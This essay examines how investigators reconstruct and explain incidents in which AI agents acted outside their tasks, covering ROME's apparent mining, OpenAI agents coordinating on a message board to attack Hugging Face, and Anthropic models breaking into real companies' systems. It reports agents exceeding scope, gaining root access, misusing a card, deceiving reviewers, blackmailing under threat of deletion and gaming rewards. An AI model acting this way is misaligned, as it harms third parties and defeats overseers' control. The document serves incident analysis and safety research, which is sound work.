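The first evidence in the case of ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, came from outside the agent's records. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces the model, says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, which earns coins by performing calculations for a blockchain.

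The team first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept coming back at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared three sets of records:

1. The firewall's alerts gave the times of the suspicious traffic.
2. Measurements from the servers showed what the machines were doing at those times.
3. The training records showed which *episodes*, or attempts at a task, were in progress.

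The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team checked the model's logs for those episodes and found the tool calls that had led to the traffic. None of the task instructions called for mining or for the connection that the agent opened to an outside machine, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

The matching times prove less if episodes with code execution were running most of the time. Suppose there were 20 alerts at random times. If these episodes occupied a tenth of the training period, the chance that all 20 alerts would fall within them by accident would be negligible (0.1²⁰). If many episodes ran in parallel and occupied 95% of the period, the chance would be about 36% (0.95²⁰). *Let It Flow* doesn't report the number of alerts or how much of the period these episodes occupied, so the tool calls are stronger evidence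 than the matching times.

Even if the traffic coincided with the agent's episodes, the agent may not have intended to mine. The training tasks drew on thousands of public code repositories, and if one contained a hidden mining program, the agent might have started it unknowingly by running the code. The text of the tool calls would show whether the agent wrote or requested the mining program itself. The team reports that the agent initiated the relevant calls, but its account of the incident doesn't include their text.

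The paper also doesn't give the number of processors involved, the hours they spent mining or the value of any earnings. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent as "attempting" to mine, while the paper states that the agent diverted processors from training. Both may be right, since an agent can use processor time without earning any cryptocurrency.

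A payout address would help settle this. Mining software normally needs an address to receive its earnings, often through a *pool*, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards. Outsiders could check the blockchain for payments to that address during the training period, unless the currency hides them, and could search for the address elsewhere. Finding it in a public tutorial would suggest that the agent had copied an example. If someone was actively using the address, that person might have set up the mining. *Let It Flow* does not name an address or a pool.

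### How few cases involve money

No report published by OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI or the ROME team shows an agent obtaining money it could spend. Mythos 5 looked for money without success. The agents in AISI's exercise acquired accounts, and OpenAI's agents acquired access, data and computing power. The list of affected services in OpenAI's case grew after the first disclosure. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) mentions customer environments on other AI infrastructure services, which are also access and computing power. ROME may have earned some cryptocurrency, but nobody has published evidence that it did. In the Lobstar Wilde case, money went from the agent's wallet to a stranger.

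The closest example to an agent spending someone else's money comes from a simulation. During training, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in a sandbox. In other training tasks, the model guessed card numbers and security codes. The websites were imitations, so no one lost anything. If an agent made a real purchase with a colleague's card, a bank investigating it would see a valid card and a plausible ticket.

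It is hard to say how common such cases are outside the laboratories. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, not by what the agent gained. The companies' disclosures come largely from security tests, where an agent seldom needs to buy anything. If a deployed agent made an unauthorised £180 purchase, the firm using it would probably dispute the charge with its bank, and the case might never reach a public record of AI incidents.

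## How investigators know whether they have found everything

Suppose the office firm traces the £180 label printer to one run and confirms every step with the shop's records. Another run could still have opened a courier account the same week without the firm knowing. Checking the events in a reconstruction doesn't reveal the ones it leaves out, so investigators need other ways to judge whether it is complete.

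### Missed incidents, runs and steps

A missed *incident* is a separate case that nobody knows about, such as the courier account. A missed *run* is an unknown run that contributed to a known incident, such as one that found the card details and left them in the shared notes for the run that bought the printer. A missed *step* is an unknown action within a known run, such as a refused payment before the one that went through.

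Traces on a victim's systems can point to runs that investigators missed. While attacking a real company it had mistaken for its target, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them. An investigator could try to match each account to one of the four known runs against that company. Any unmatched account would suggest a fifth run, another laboratory's agent or a human intruder.

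Investigators also have to define what "everything" covers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face up to 13 July, and their remit did not include whether the agents had used their message board to attack anyone else. Anthropic's final search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs.

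In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its first scan had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. This was about three months before the earliest incidents in the July report, which dated from April. Anthropic says it used AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

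It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

A two-stage search can miss an incident at either stage. If the first stage catches 95% of incidents and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the whole search catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The second stage can't recover anything the first discards. For instance, if an agent ran a ready-made program that connected to the internet without printing any addresses, the transcript might contain no sign for the first stage to detect.

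The four incidents also don't include Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer during AISI's exercise. AISI ran that exercise, so a developer that searches only its own transcripts can't expect to find everything its models have done elsewhere.

### What a clean sample can show

Investigators who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of all the relevant items is missing from their records. The chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all present is

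(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a sample of 100 has no misses, the 95% upper bound on the missing share *p* is the value that would make that result only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0295, so the investigators can be 95% confident that less than about 3% is missing. For a sample of *n* with no misses, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is about 1% for a sample of 300 and about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000.

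Random sampling works well for finding common things, such as messages on a busy board, but poorly for rare ones. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

The same problem affects any check of the about 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage set aside. If people read 3,000 of them at random and found no incident, they could conclude that fewer than 0.1% contained one. But 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000 transcripts, so the check would provide almost no evidence about whether a fifth incident exists.

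In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To use such a result to put an upper limit on how common these attacks were, a reader would need to know how many runs the scan covered and how often it would have recognised an attack.

### How METR and Redwood Research measured their coverage

The team investigating OpenAI's agents could estimate how complete its set of transcripts was by matching messages on the main board to the transcripts. If the team picked a message at random and couldn't find its author in the transcripts, one might be missing.

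OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. On its second visit, the team could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six.

An unmatched message can mean that the transcript is missing or that the searcher overlooked it. The team's analysis agents had apparently missed half of the authors they could have found, which made the dataset look less complete than it was. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to the transcripts the team had. Allowing for overlooked matches, it estimated that the dataset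 contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

Before the second visit, the team asked for broader data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set and describe its limits, because collecting more would take much longer. After its own test confirmed how much data was missing, OpenAI invited the team back to examine a fuller set.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every transcript from the cybersecurity test between 7 and 13 July that contained the main board's location followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. The first search supposedly used the same text as one of its indicators, so it must have been narrower in some other way. It may have required several indicators or covered fewer runs.

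In the team's new sample of 100 messages, seven lacked a known action, and one of those also lacked a known agent. The table gives the upper bounds implied by these results and, for comparison, by a clean sample.

| Result in a sample of 100 | Share missing in the sample | 95% upper bound on the share missing |
|---|---|---|
| No misses (for comparison) | 0% | 3.0% |
| One message without a known agent | 1% | 4.7% |
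| Seven messages without a known action | 7% | about 13% |

METR concluded that agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. This fits the sample's best estimate of 99%, though the lower bound is only a little over 95%. METR estimates that its coverage of what those agents did on the board is lower, at a bit over 90%, because container resets and early cut-offs removed parts of many transcripts. The sample is consistent with coverage as low as 87%.

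These percentages describe messages, and the share of runs could be quite different. Suppose 10 runs post 1,000 messages each and another 100 runs post 10 each. An investigator who had only the first 10 runs would have 91% of the messages but 9% of the runs. To measure coverage of runs, an investigator should sample from a list of runs, such as the operator's record of every job it started.

The sample also came from the main board, and the final text search selected transcripts that mentioned that board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without opening the board could be missing from both the sample and the search results, and the test would not detect the omission. The older set reduces this risk somewhat, because OpenAI had selected it using signs of the intrusion itself.

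Agents also communicated through other channels, including fields attached to stored files, an outside file-sharing service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through its package repository was on the main board. This estimate was consistent with what the team had seen, but the team did not check it carefully. The team's scans of the transcripts suggested that channels outside the repository carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

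The team's filter kept only names beginning with "zz", which matched 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million files and directories on the board. The team also looked at the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they weren't deliberate messages. A random sample suggested that over 90% of them came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, so most were still relevant to the wider story.

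### Estimating what two searches both missed

Investigators can also estimate a total by searching twice and counting the items found both times. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one person at the office firm reads transcripts and finds 12 unauthorised purchases. Another works only from bank statements and finds 10, of which 8 are also on the first list. The second person found 8 of the 12 purchases already known, or two thirds. If that person also found two thirds of all the purchases, the total must be 15. In general, if the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

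*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Here *N* = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14 different purchases, so about one is probably still missing.

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its widest search found four, including those three. The formula gives *N* = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the searches found every incident, but there are several reasons not to rely on this estimate.

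The formula assumes that the searches are *independent*, meaning that an incident found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the widest search, so it could have chosen a filter that suited them. Finding them again was useful evidence that the search worked, but only weak evidence that it would find an unfamiliar incident.

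Two searches can also overlap too much because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 incidents, 10 conspicuous and 10 well hidden. Each search finds eight conspicuous incidents and one hidden one, for a total of nine. If each search's finds are random within each group, the expected overlap is 6.5. The formula then gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12, although the true total is 20. This kind of dependence increases *m*, which is in the denominator, so the estimate is too low.

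Anthropic used AI to review transcripts in both searches, so the reviewer could easily misjudge the same incident twice. The formula also requires every incident to have some chance of appearing in each search, but the first search could not have found the fourth incident because it was not in the transcripts examined in July.

The number of incidents is also very small. Even if the searches had been independent, a search that finds only 37% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all three known ones. If the widest search had found only 37%, its four incidents would imply a total of about 11.

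The estimate can also be too high if the two searches look for different things. METR's two sets contained about 285 and 1,196 transcripts, with roughly 180 in common. The formula would give a total of about 1,900 runs, compared with the 1,300 the team had. But one search looked for signs of the intrusion and the other for use of the board, so the small overlap doesn't show that 600 runs are missing.

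Searches are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence. Anthropic could compare the incidents its reviewers found in transcripts with connections in network logs, because an agent's misleading account of its actions would not affect the logs. Victims' reports, a third source, would have contributed little here, because the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If the second search finds nothing, *m* is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

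### AI analysts and their errors

In all of these cases, investigators used AI for most of the reading. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused the material, and also had it list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The clusters in Hugging Face's published reconstruction average fewer than three actions each, so there are still roughly 6,280 of them, far more than most readers would check.

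Investigators can miss a step that is in the log if it is misclassified. If the model labelled a real theft of credentials as decoy activity, the theft would still count towards the total number of actions but would be missing from the reconstructed sequence of events.

METR and Redwood Research relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and its safety filters hindered the work until OpenAI switched them off for the team. The analysis agents often directed large groups of subagents and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The team ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. It didn't have time to read much of the analysis from some of these searches, including the one on large joint projects, so the reports may contain findings that the investigators never saw.

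The team documented several errors:

- While preparing a draft figure, one agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 examples, of which only three to six were real.

A person can correct false alarms like those in the last search fairly easily by reading the transcript, but when an AI analyst misses an incident, there is no flagged transcript to check. AI analysts are therefore better suited to finding evidence that something happened than to establishing that nothing else did. Similarly, Anthropic trusts its own AI graders most when they compare two conditions, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both, and it urges more caution about absolute rates. That caution applies here because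 a claim to have found every incident depends on an absolute count.

Summaries can also understate misconduct. One of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the team to review the case, said the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The team found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

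Anthropic measured a similar effect with a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8. When the monitor read the Mythos 5 transcript with the chain of thought included, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

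Removing the reasoning sometimes makes the review worse. The monitor caught the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model largely because the model had written that it had caused harm. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. An investigator should therefore run the review with and without the reasoning, and read the transcripts on which the two results disagree.

A model used to analyse the evidence might also deceive the investigators. METR's team couldn't rule this out because the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The team also worried that reading the transcripts might encourage the model to cooperate with the other agents again. A model from another developer would reduce this risk and be less likely to share the blind spots of the model under investigation. Hugging Face didn't know it had this advantage when it chose GLM-5.2, because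 no one had yet identified the intruder's models.

### The case for using AI analysts anyway

If investigators don't use an imperfect AI review, they usually have to leave most of the records unread. If a typical transcript in METR's set had three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to finish it. The whole set would take about 195,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work. METR's team had three people and six days. It used $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, which is far less than 150 hours of an expert's time would cost.

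The team believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. It also says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. If the team had carefully read only a few transcripts, it would have had a reliable account of those runs but might have missed the cooperation among hundreds of other runs.

Investigators can also measure an AI analyst's performance by planting known cases. The firm could copy 50 transcripts of unauthorised purchases, change the names and amounts, and mix them with the month's real records. If the AI found 45, its catch rate for purchases of that kind would be about 90%. The firm could then change the AI's instructions and run the test again. This would be hard to do with human readers because they would remember the cases.

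Planted cases can test only for behaviour that someone has already thought of. METR's team couldn't have planted falsified tool calls in its first search for deception, because it didn't yet know that agents had learned to make them.

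## Which conditions caused the acquisition

Even a complete list of an agent's steps doesn't explain why the agent took them. The office firm may be able to document every step the agent took to buy the £180 label printer and still not know what to change. It could limit the card's spending, rewrite the purchasing rules or switch to another model, but each remedy addresses a different cause.

### Triggers, enabling conditions and standing tendencies

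A *trigger* is an event that sets off the conduct at a particular moment. An *enabling condition* is a feature of the surroundings that makes the conduct possible. A *standing tendency* is a model's disposition to act in a certain way across many situations. Suppose the manager had asked the run to print address labels and the firm's own printer had jammed. The table lists the possible causes of that purchase and of three real cases.

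| Case | Trigger | Enabling condition | Possible tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label printer | The firm's printer jams | A card without a limit | Spending money to get past an obstacle |
| Anthropic's internal research model | The target machine shuts down after 24 hours | An unintended route to the internet | Reading evidence in whatever way lets the task continue |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cuts off its own target | The same route, and a broken command for giving up | Looking for another target |
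| OpenAI's agents in July | An agent concludes that its exercise is impossible | A shared package repository with unknown flaws | Persistence and a readiness to cheat |

The Opus 4.6 case is the break-in that Anthropic found in August. The model could no longer reach its target because it had given the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that it couldn't finish and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to abandon the task seven more times.

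Logs can record triggers and enabling conditions, but not tendencies, which concern what the model would do in other runs. The last column therefore contains hypotheses that investigators need to test.

### The but-for test

Investigators often begin with the *but-for test*, which counts a condition as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the card had a £40 limit, the bank would have refused the £180 payment, so the missing limit passes the test. So does the shop being open that day. The test identifies necessary conditions, but someone still has to decide which are worth changing.

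The but-for test fails when several agents independently reach the same result. OpenAI reports that on 9 July one of its agents gained root access (full control) within the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and that another agent independently gained the same access later that night. The outcome to explain is that at least one agent had root access by morning. If either agent had failed, the other would still have had it. Neither agent's success passes the test, so the outcome seems to have no cause.

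As a remedy, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed letting the investigator imagine a change in the circumstances before asking the but-for question. Here, the investigator imagines that the later agent failed.

| Earlier agent | Later agent (imagined) | Does any agent have root access? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| Fails | Fails | No |

The outcome now depends on the earlier agent, so its success counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the later agent's success a cause. The imagined change must leave the outcome in place as long as the suspected cause is present, as it does in the top row. Without some such restriction, an investigator could pick circumstances that turned almost anything into a cause. (Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which investigators may hold other facts only as they really were. The two successes then form one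 cause together, and each is a part of it.)

Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a measure of how much each cause contributed. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Each of the two agents scores 1/2. If ten agents had independently gained the access, each would score 1/10.

To prevent a recurrence, investigators should look for conditions that all the routes shared. METR found that PHASEONE10841 founded the main message board without knowing that other agents had started one about five hours earlier. Stopping that one agent would probably not have stopped the agents from communicating. But both boards depended on a repository where every agent could see what the others had left, so the shared repository passes the ordinary but-for test.

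### Resampling as a test of cause

The but-for question asks about something that didn't happen, and accident investigators can rarely stage it. With an AI model they can come close, by resampling:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before the action in question.
2. Decide exactly what will count as taking that action.
3. Make two versions of the transcript up to that point, and change one thing in one of them.
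4. Let the model continue many times from each version.
5. Compare how often it takes the action.

The unchanged version is necessary because replays vary, so an action may disappear after an edit by chance.

A small edit to a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on finding out why models misbehave, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed this instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

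Investigators can also vary a condition by degrees. The same essay describes a coding task in which a check prevented the model Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work until it had fixed many existing errors. The model found a way around the check in 13% of runs, and this rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. A steady trend is better evidence than a single comparison, because an accidental feature of one edit would be unlikely to produce it.

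### The scope reminder

Anthropic used resampling to test whether a reminder would have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers inserted a user message near the model's harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. They placed the message either immediately before the model's next step or up to three steps earlier.

To express the effect as a share, let *p*₁ be the proportion of replays that continue without the reminder and *p*₀ the proportion that continue with it. The share of continued cases that the reminder would have stopped is

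(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

| Turns between reminder and action | Replays that stopped | Replays that continued | Share the reminder would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | (1.00 − 0.10) / 1.00 = 90% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% | 100% | |

The result equals the proportion that stopped only because every replay without a reminder continued, which makes *p*₁ equal to 1.

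The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the two sets of replays differ in no other way. Both start from the same transcript, but a user message also interrupts the model, which may have its own effect. In another of Anthropic's experiments, placing a neutral statement at the start of the internal research model's reasoning raised the rate at which the model stopped from 5.5% to 14%. A neutral message is therefore a useful control.

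The formula also assumes that the reminder never makes a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped. If it sometimes does, the formula gives only the smallest possible share. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, because none of its replays without the reminder stopped.

Finally, the replays must resemble the incident, and investigators need enough of them. If each percentage came from 20 replays, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% figure would run from about 19% to 64%. The difference between 90% and 0% would still be clear, but the difference between 45% and 40% could be due to chance.

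The results cast doubt on Anthropic's July conclusion that Claude would probably never have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. An instruction at the start of the run would have been dozens of turns old when Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, and more than a thousand turns old when it succeeded. If a reminder loses more than half its effect within three turns, an instruction that old might have had little effect.

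The replays began after the model was already on a harmful course, so they don't show whether a clear rule at the start would have kept it from forming the plan. AISI's exercise provides some evidence that it wouldn't have. The prompt identified the networks in scope, but Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, recognising the limit also often didn't stop the model from crossing it.

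### Showing Opus 4.7 that it lacked authorisation

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic replayed that transcript unmodified and with three different additions: a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, and a more forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access.

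| Version | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record serves as a control because it added information about the company but none about permission. The model's conduct hardly changed when the record was added. (Its beliefs about the target are a separate question.) By contrast, the banner would have stopped the model in at least (0.69 − 0.23) / 0.69, or about two thirds, of the replays in which it acted against the company.

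The size of the reduction depends on which actions the investigator counts. If only the more serious actions count, the share of replays containing them falls from 20.8% to 2.1%, a reduction of about 90%. These percentages would fit 48 replays of each version. If so, the 90% is less certain than it looks, because 2.1% is a single replay.

This experiment shows that a banner would have made a difference, but that doesn't make the company responsible for its absence. The operator could have given the same information in its instructions, and its note had a larger effect than the banner.

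### A decision to stop that was not typical

Anthropic restarted the internal research model many times from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped attacking. Each replay ran for up to ten actions, and the model backed away in only 5.5% of the replays.

It might still have been likely to stop eventually. If every further stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

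1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%,

and within 500 actions it would be about 94%. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has explained once why it may continue can reuse the explanation at every later step. In the extreme case, 5.5% of runs would stop at once and the rest never would. Anthropic doesn't know which picture is closer to the truth.

In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of its three models was the only one to stop when it recognised that a target was real, and called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The replays support that warning, because a single run's transcript is not enough to tell a firm tendency from a rare outcome.

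### Where resampling can mislead

A replay can't send real commands to the systems the agent attacked. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model invented the output of each tool call. An invented server might accept a password that the real one would have refused, or respond so oddly that the agent becomes suspicious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends storing copies of the file system as well as the transcript, so that investigators have less to invent. Even with those copies, live services may have changed or disappeared.

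A replay also includes everything the agent did before the chosen point. Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing misconduct already in the transcript. The choice of point can also change the result. In the reminder experiment, every replay without a reminder continued, but when Anthropic replayed a single turn from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model held back in about 23% of cases.

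AI graders decide whether each replay counts as an attack, and their errors can distort the calculated effect of the banner. If a grader recognised only 80% of Opus 4.7's attacks, the rates of 69% and 23% would appear as about 55% and 18%, but the calculated effect would still be two thirds. If it caught every attack but also flagged 10% of harmless replays, the rates would appear as about 72% and 31%, and the calculated effect would fall to 57%. People should therefore check a sample of the replays the grader judged harmless as well as those it flagged.

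Investigators also need access to the model, because running it is the best way to test why it acted as it did. OpenAI's internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted access, which is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model but prevents such tests. METR's team could not query it, and OpenAI told the team that its own researchers couldn't either. Supervised replays may still be possible because OpenAI kept the model.

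### Impossible tasks

An impossible task is the most common trigger in these cases. OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, an exercise that asks an agent to break into a program using one specified flaw. METR cites an estimate by the exercise's creators that in about 30–40% of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to break in. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This figure may be lower because an agent can sometimes get the right answer without using the specified flaw.

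These 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This association is very strong, but it doesn't show that impossibility was the cause. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board. An agent with more time has more opportunities to explore its surroundings, whether or not its task is possible. To separate the effect of impossibility from that of longer reasoning, researchers could give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task with the same limit on reasoning.

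Anthropic tested a related condition, the lack of a way out, by changing the internal research model's instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic restarted the model from around the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When restarted from a later point, after it had begun looking for other targets and was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

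That incident therefore probably happened in part because the agent had no accepted way to fail. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model tried eight times to use a command for giving up, but the command didn't work. Those attempts suggest that a working command would have ended the run. The office firm could give its agent a way to fail with an instruction such as "if you can't print the labels, tell me and stop". This is easy to add, and the agent may be more likely to follow it if the software repeats it whenever a tool fails.

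An agent given an impossible task can report that it has failed instead of attacking anyone, and whether it does so depends partly on its tendencies.

### Testing a model's tendencies

Researchers studying a model's tendencies need to test it in many new situations, not just replay one transcript. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

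Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. All three models faced the same kind of exercise, so the difference is evidence that the model itself contributed to the July incidents.

It is weaker evidence of steady progress. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates (21% and 22%) than the two newer models, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replications. But in a separate test of attempts to leave a sandbox, Anthropic reports a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%).

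The rates do not predict everyday behaviour, because an AI system ran the exercises and actively tried to draw out misconduct. A fixed exercise would probably have produced lower rates. The exercises were also simulations, so any model that concluded this was right.

A model's tendencies can also depend heavily on the situation. When Anthropic had Opus 5 take the next turn in the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. It almost always went ahead in the internal research model's transcript, at the point where that model began on its target's neighbours. A firm that chose its model based on one such test could be badly misled.

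Some experiments look for what produced the tendency. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from a common starting point, one of them with more exercises that teach appropriate limits. An AI grader scored how far each version bent its reasoning to suit its task, from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. The version with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8, and the other, which Anthropic released, averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

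OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to gain control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI reports that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. This trend suggests that rewards may have strengthened the habit, but it doesn't prove it, since other things also change over a training run.

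### The effect of the production set-up

OpenAI's agents ran without the instructions and safeguards that accompany its commercial products. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production set-up. A reduction of that size would mean that the production set-up prevented at least 99% of such cases in the test.

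That is a much larger effect than any single safeguard usually has, but the report calls the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best result, not a typical one. One passage attributes the effect to ChatGPT's set-up and another to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both set-ups combine a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with the surrounding software, so the comparison changes at least two things at once. Testing each separately would show which one an operator needs.

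Anthropic also estimated what an absent safeguard would have done. Claude Code, its coding product, has a mode in which a second model checks each action and can block it. Applied to the transcripts, this check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was blocked again.

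### Operational failure or model failure

In July, Anthropic blamed its test software and operations more than its models' alignment. Among other reasons, it noted that internet access had been misconfigured, that it was arguably reasonable for the models to assume everything was simulated, and that the newest model chose to stop.

By September, Anthropic had come to describe the models' conduct as misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause and believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The replays had weakened the argument based on the newest model's restraint, and Anthropic no longer accepted the models' statements about a simulation as proof of what they believed.

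The change makes the September account more credible, since a developer has an interest in blaming the test environment rather than its model. OpenAI's account deserves some scepticism for the same reason. The company acknowledges misaligned behaviour but attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Yet in May, an agent that couldn't complete an ordinary spreadsheet task had already tried to reach the internet through the same repository. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

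Both explanations can pass the but-for test. Without a route to the internet, the agents could not have reached outside organisations, and a model that stopped when its task proved impossible would not have used the route. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare the model with itself in a sealed environment, which makes the open connection the cause, or with other models on the same open connection, which makes the model the cause.

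AISI's exercise allows the latter comparison because every run had internet access by design, yet only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions. Internet access can't explain that difference, though faulty prompts in some runs and accounts left behind by earlier agents may explain part of it. So in October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed. It also maintained that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave.

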